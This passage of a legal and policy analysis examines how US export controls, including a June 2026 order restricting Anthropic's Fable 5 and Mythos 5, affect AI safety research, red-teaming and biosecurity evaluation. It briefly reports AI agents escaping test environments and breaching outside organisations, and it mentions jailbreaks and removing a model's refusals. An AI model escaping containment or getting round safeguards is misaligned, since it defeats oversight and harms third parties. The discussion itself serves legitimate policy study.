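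The government can also act first in an emergency and explain soon afterwards. A developer that won would therefore probably get reasons and a chance to respond, which are worth having even though the restriction would stay in force. In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked whether the department had given Anthropic the factual basis for its concern and an opportunity to fix the problem. A court could require both without deciding how dangerous the model was.

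Competitors have weaker grounds for a court challenge because an is-informed letter binds only the company that BIS has notified. Just Security notes that the government does not publish these letters. That is unfair to others mainly because they cannot plan, and BIS could reduce the secrecy voluntarily. Moloney (2025) recommends that officials give companies on the Entity List fact-based reasons and cite the ECRA provisions they rely on. The same practice would suit is-informed letters.

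### What a new statute could fix

BIS can restrict service to weapons programs or to known military-intelligence users without new legislation. It could also extend section 744.6 to foreign armed forces, because Congress granted that power in 2022. A license requirement for all foreign use of a hosted model, or any control on publishing weights, would be much safer in court with a new statute. Control of purely domestic deployment requires a new statute.

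The wording of that statute would matter even after *Loper Bright*. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Barczewski 2024) suggests that Congress may respond to the decision by delegating power more expressly. If Congress told BIS to decide which AI capabilities are dangerous enough to need a license, a judge would have to respect that delegation and would ask only whether BIS had stayed within it. The judge would no longer have to decide whether AI fits into a list of weapons and foreign services. Congress could also restore ordinary review, which would give companies a real chance to contest weak evidence.

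No statute could remove the First Amendment limits on licensing speech, or the right to fair notice and a fair procedure. The Constitution may also limit how BIS imposes penalties. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. Miller & Chevalier think the decision could restrict export-control penalties. The government would reply that the Court has long let agencies decide some disputes without a jury, in fields such as immigration and tariffs. If the courts rejected that argument, BIS would have to prove its penalty cases in federal court, but it could still refuse licenses.

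## Effects on AI safety research

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, while the government was pressing the company to fix Fable 5's safeguards. Safety researchers often work with foreign colleagues, and part of their job is to make models misbehave so that someone can fix the problem. Export controls can make both activities legally risky. Most of the evidence comes from item controls, including the June order, but much of it also applies to activity rules.

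### Lost access in June 2026

Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, and Fable 5 once the controls ended. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals. Officials may have meant the controls to exclude them. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the administration had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but left the idea out of its June executive order after the industry objected.

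Three days into the shutdown, Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could exclude "some of the very researchers needed to fix the problems" that worried the government. Anthropic still built its new classifier within 18 days, so the order did not prevent the repair. The order may have slowed the work, but the company does not appear to have published how many employees it excluded or which projects they had to stop.

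Outside companies lost a cyberdefense tool. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), and many companies were using it to find software flaws and test their defenses. A security team can hardly work together on a model that only its American members may use. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that a blunt restriction could "fracture teams" and push people into less transparent workarounds.

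On June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, asked the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, their open letter argued that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak only let people review code for security problems. The signers, who included executives at Google and Adobe, thought the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported just over 40 signers that evening, and there were more than a hundred by June 16.

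The signers know how security teams work, though some of their companies also wanted the models. Their letter is good evidence that defenders lost something useful. Nobody appears to have shown that an attack succeeded because of that loss.

The order also shut out allied governments. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defense.

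The order may have had a lasting effect on foreign testers by making Anthropic more cautious about them, but the public record does not establish this. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. But the June controls had ended by then, Anthropic had not explained its decision, and OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency had also just begun testing the older Mythos 5.

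An activity rule would affect foreign staff differently than the June order did. Section 744.6 treats a Canadian engineer in San Francisco like her American colleagues, so the rule would not keep her from a model because of her citizenship. But it could make the Americans worry about their own work, which the June order did not do.

### The foreign share of American AI researchers

There is no public figure for the share of foreign nationals at any leading AI company. The most quoted national estimate comes from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, which used publications and citations to identify 217 leading AI researchers at American institutions between 2010 and 2021. Seventy percent of them were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and China was the most common place of origin.

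That figure probably overstates how many people a nationality rule would exclude. The deemed-export rule does not apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents, and CSET did not determine the researchers' immigration status. Most of the 217 were also late in their careers or retired, so they may not resemble the staff of a frontier lab.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) looked at researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Among those working at American institutions, 31 percent had earned their undergraduate degrees in the United States and 27 percent in China. Six years later, 87 of the 100 Chinese-educated researchers were still at American institutions. Many may since have become permanent residents.

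Younger researchers are more likely to lack that status. Kraus (2025) notes in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that noncitizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields. An order like the one in June would therefore probably most affect recent graduates, who do much of the daily work of testing and repairing models.

### The intrusion-software rule

BIS once proposed a rule that threatened people who look for dangerous flaws, and took more than six years to replace it. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to control products for creating and operating "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defenses to extract data or change how a program runs. The members wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. In May 2015 BIS proposed requiring licenses to export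 these products, and the technology for developing intrusion software, to every country except Canada.

Security researchers objected that the rule would cover their reports. A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by writing an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. She might have needed a license to send the exploit privately to a software company in Germany, or to explain it to a foreign colleague in her own office. She could have posted it publicly online without a license, because the EAR exclude published information. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, because its engineers in many countries discuss flaws with each other.

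After receiving more than 260 comments, BIS dropped the proposal and promised a new version. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". BIS adopted the exemption in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022. A researcher can now report a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyze it with them, without a license under that control. BIS also created a license exception for many other exports of the controlled products, with much tighter limits for users in countries such as China and Russia.

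The exemption is a useful model for AI because it depends on why people share information and who receives it. But the long delay left the United States without a specific control on these surveillance tools for more than six years, although its encryption rules covered some of them. The exemption would do little for most people who test AI models for biological risks, because if a chatbot explains how to make a toxin, the controlled information concerns biology, not intrusion software.

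### The Roth case

Researchers also fear prosecution. John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project that used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of drones. He gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to the project's technical data, and he took some of his research files to China in 2006. The university's export-control officer had warned him that the arms rules applied.

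In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of violating the Arms Export Control Act, among other offenses, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. The Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2011, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List.

Because the students were working in Tennessee, much of Roth's crime consisted of supervising them. But his case is a poor guide to most AI safety research, because few people who study language models are in his position. He was doing military development work under a restricted contract, which the exclusion for fundamental research did not protect, and he ignored a direct warning.

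University export-control offices have used the case in staff training ever since. Nobody appears to have measured whether professors turned away foreign students or military contracts because of the case. Universities that handle controlled research commonly use technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled material and how the university will protect it.

### Interpretability research on open weights

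Interpretability researchers study how a model produces its answers, for example by finding which internal signals make it refuse a request. They can do most of this work on open weights without a license. The published exclusion covers weights that anyone may download and pass on, so a researcher can analyze them with a foreign student. The exclusion for fundamental research covers her drafts and early results if she intends to publish. Neither exclusion covers weights that a developer keeps private or gives only to approved researchers who may not share them. Work on those weights still seldom needs a license unless it goes to an embargoed country or a listed party, because no list entry now covers ordinary model weights.

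Section 744.6 is unlikely to cover a paper published for anyone to read. A future license requirement for releasing model weights would be a bigger problem because it could keep new models from outside researchers altogether, as the ACLU and its co-signers feared in 2024. Researchers could still answer many basic questions with older models, but they could not check whether the newest ones had learned to deceive their users.

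### Testing an unreleased model

Private testing is hard to fit within the exclusions because the developer keeps both the model and the results confidential. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators may ask it to design pathogen sequences and write matching laboratory protocols. They sometimes substitute harmless organisms, and they also try to bypass the model's safeguards. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the prompts, answers and reports can contain controlled technology, such as unpublished methods for producing ricin or the Nipah virus. Showing that technology to a Canadian evaluator in San Francisco is a deemed export.

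A test involving only citizens and permanent residents avoids that problem. The EAR also require no license for many releases of biological technology to nationals of Australia Group countries, which include most Western allies. Material that a model merely repeats from a textbook is not controlled.

It is uncertain whether export controls cover what a model adds to public information. Just Security argues that a model can combine scattered public facts into new controlled information, and that an answer to one user is not publication. When the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, every model produced information that probably fell under ITAR, the State Department's arms export rules. The institute worked with an expert who had classified such data for the department, but nobody checked the answers by building anything from them. The tests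 show that the problem can arise but don't measure how often it does.

ITAR is the harder regime for an international team because it requires permission for almost every release of controlled data to a foreigner. Its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover biological agents. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, permission can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish testing within weeks. Officials can approve named foreigners for several years at a time, which helps a permanent team but not a developer that suddenly needs a specialist. ITAR has a policy of denying permission for Chinese nationals, so companies may have to exclude them from some weapons tests, according to Just Security.

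The activity rule can worry even an American who tests a model alone. If she gets the model to describe how to modify a pathogen, she might wonder whether she has performed a service that "may assist" the design of a biological weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think she has not, because testing a model is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. They are surely right, since her work helps no weapons program. But BIS had not confirmed this when they wrote and apparently still has not, so a cautious lawyer might advise against the most realistic tests. In October 2025 OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked the White House for general authorizations.

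### Joint work with Chinese researchers

The leading American researchers in CSET's study collaborated with researchers from China more often than with those from any other foreign country. Joint work carries the least legal risk when both sides study open models, use public methods and intend to publish everything. In that case the Entity List's license requirements do not apply, even if the Chinese partner's university is on the list.

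A project can lose this protection if the American contributes a company's private code, or if a sponsor can stop publication for proprietary reasons. Under Section 744.6, it also matters whom the partner works for. Many safety techniques make a model follow instructions more reliably, which a military-intelligence agency would value. An American who knows that the partner works for such an agency may need a license to help privately, even with safety research. If the project includes training a model for the partner, BIS's May 2025 statement is another reason to ask who will use the model.

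Export controls can also make it difficult to warn a developer about a weakness in its model. Suppose an American finds that Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, will explain how to produce a toxin once someone removes its refusals. She can tell Moonshot that the weakness exists. But if she privately sends the full instructions and they contain controlled technology, she is exporting that technology to China and probably needs a license. The rules contain no exemption for a developer that could get the same answer from its own model, though this makes the restriction look pointless.

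### Sharing details of dangerous capabilities

The EAR still create an incentive to publish dangerous biological information rather than share it privately, as security researchers complained about their own field in 2015. Posting a dangerous protocol publicly can take it outside the EAR, but sending it in confidence to a specialist from a country outside the Australia Group may require a license. A responsible researcher would want to tell the specialist and keep the protocol off the internet.

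A researcher can avoid most of the export-control risk by reporting that a model gave substantial help with a pathogen without including the steps, because such a report contains little or no controlled technology. She can also give the steps to U.S. citizens and permanent residents at the developer or in the U.S. government. To share them with foreign officials, she may be able to use an EAR license exception that covers some agencies working with the United States or its allies on biodefense. The exception does not cover commercial use, and ITAR may require separate permission.

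But the people who have to fix a problem often need the details. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a paper by experts at American, British and Swiss institutions, who exposed weaknesses in the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders and helped to fix them. AI tools had made the weaknesses possible. Delaying such exchanges by a month could leave weaknesses unfixed for longer.

Publishing the details can also be legally risky. Under ITAR, information enters the public domain only through certain channels, so an online post that satisfies the EAR may not satisfy ITAR. Section 744.6 could apply to a researcher who writes for a particular weapons program, no matter how openly she publishes.

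### The case for limiting release

Restrictions can also reduce risk. Attackers can download open weights as easily as interpretability researchers can. If a new model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, delaying its release would give evaluators time to test it under supervision and governments time to prepare.

Testing AI models can itself be dangerous. ITPro reports that Anthropic admitted its AI agents had escaped from test environments and breached outside organizations. A government has good reason to ask who runs such tests and how the testers contain the model.

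The threat of liability may also encourage companies to test more carefully. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a developer could be responsible if its public model gave controlled biological information to foreigners, so it has a reason to check for this before release. Officials could add that Anthropic built its new classifier only after the June order. But Toner told the Financial Times that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks. If so, a rule that required perfect safeguards would stop releases without making models much safer.

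The argument for restriction is strongest when applied to publishing the weights of a model that is well ahead of its rivals. It is much weaker as a reason to deny evaluators access to a model the developer still controls, because their tests are the best way to learn whether releasing it would be dangerous.

### Drafting a rule that protects research

BIS could begin by adding a written research exclusion to the weapons and military-intelligence prohibitions. Its 2024 wording was too broad, so a better version would cover publishing, teaching and open research, but not private services to a listed user. The government could then no longer stop a public paper that it expects a weapons program to read, though the First Amendment would probably prevent it from doing so in most cases anyway.

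Confidential testing needs a separate exclusion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could model on the one for vulnerability disclosure. It could cover honest attempts to find a model's dangerous abilities, along with reports to the developer or to a government body that can reduce the risk. But a person doing weapons research could claim the exclusion by calling the work an evaluation. BIS could require evaluators to keep records of their prompts and results, though this would burden small academic groups more than large companies. BIS's 2024 proposal would also have exempted certain work for the U.S. government. That exemption might protect a contractor testing models for a federal agency, but not one hired by a developer.

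A general license, called a license exception in the EAR, would let anyone who met its conditions share controlled information without applying each time. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting it to approved organizations and to foreigners from low-risk countries, and requiring staff screening, records and audits. It would remove most of the delay for British and Canadian evaluators, while Chinese nationals would probably not qualify. But BIS could no longer examine each person in advance, so a dishonest employee could pass on a protocol before any audit. A general license would suit deemed exports better than it would suit the activity rule. Congress has told BIS to deny permission for material help with weapons, so for the activity rule it would be simpler to state that honest testing is not "support".

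BIS could also raise the knowledge standard, so that a researcher needed a license only if she knew that a listed program *would* use her help. This would protect people who publish papers or answer questions on public forums. But it would also let a consultant keep working if she only suspected that her client served military intelligence, and it would make cases harder for prosecutors to win. BIS could limit these drawbacks by applying the higher standard only to research and publication and keeping the present one for private contracts. BIS could still stop a particular project by sending a notice.

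None of these changes to section 744.6 would have helped Anthropic's foreign employees in June, because the order restricted them by nationality under the item rules. An emergency order could instead exempt staff and outside evaluators whom the developer has already vetted. Just Security recommends light checks for most employees, closer review for those who run weapons tests, and the strictest scrutiny for those who can move weights or disable safeguards. Reviewers would look mainly at conduct and foreign contacts.

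Vetting will miss some spies, and intrusive checks may drive away honest researchers. California law also complicates vetting, because an employee can ask for a copy of a report an outside investigator prepares on her. But the government already accepted a broader exemption than this one in June, when it let all of Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again.
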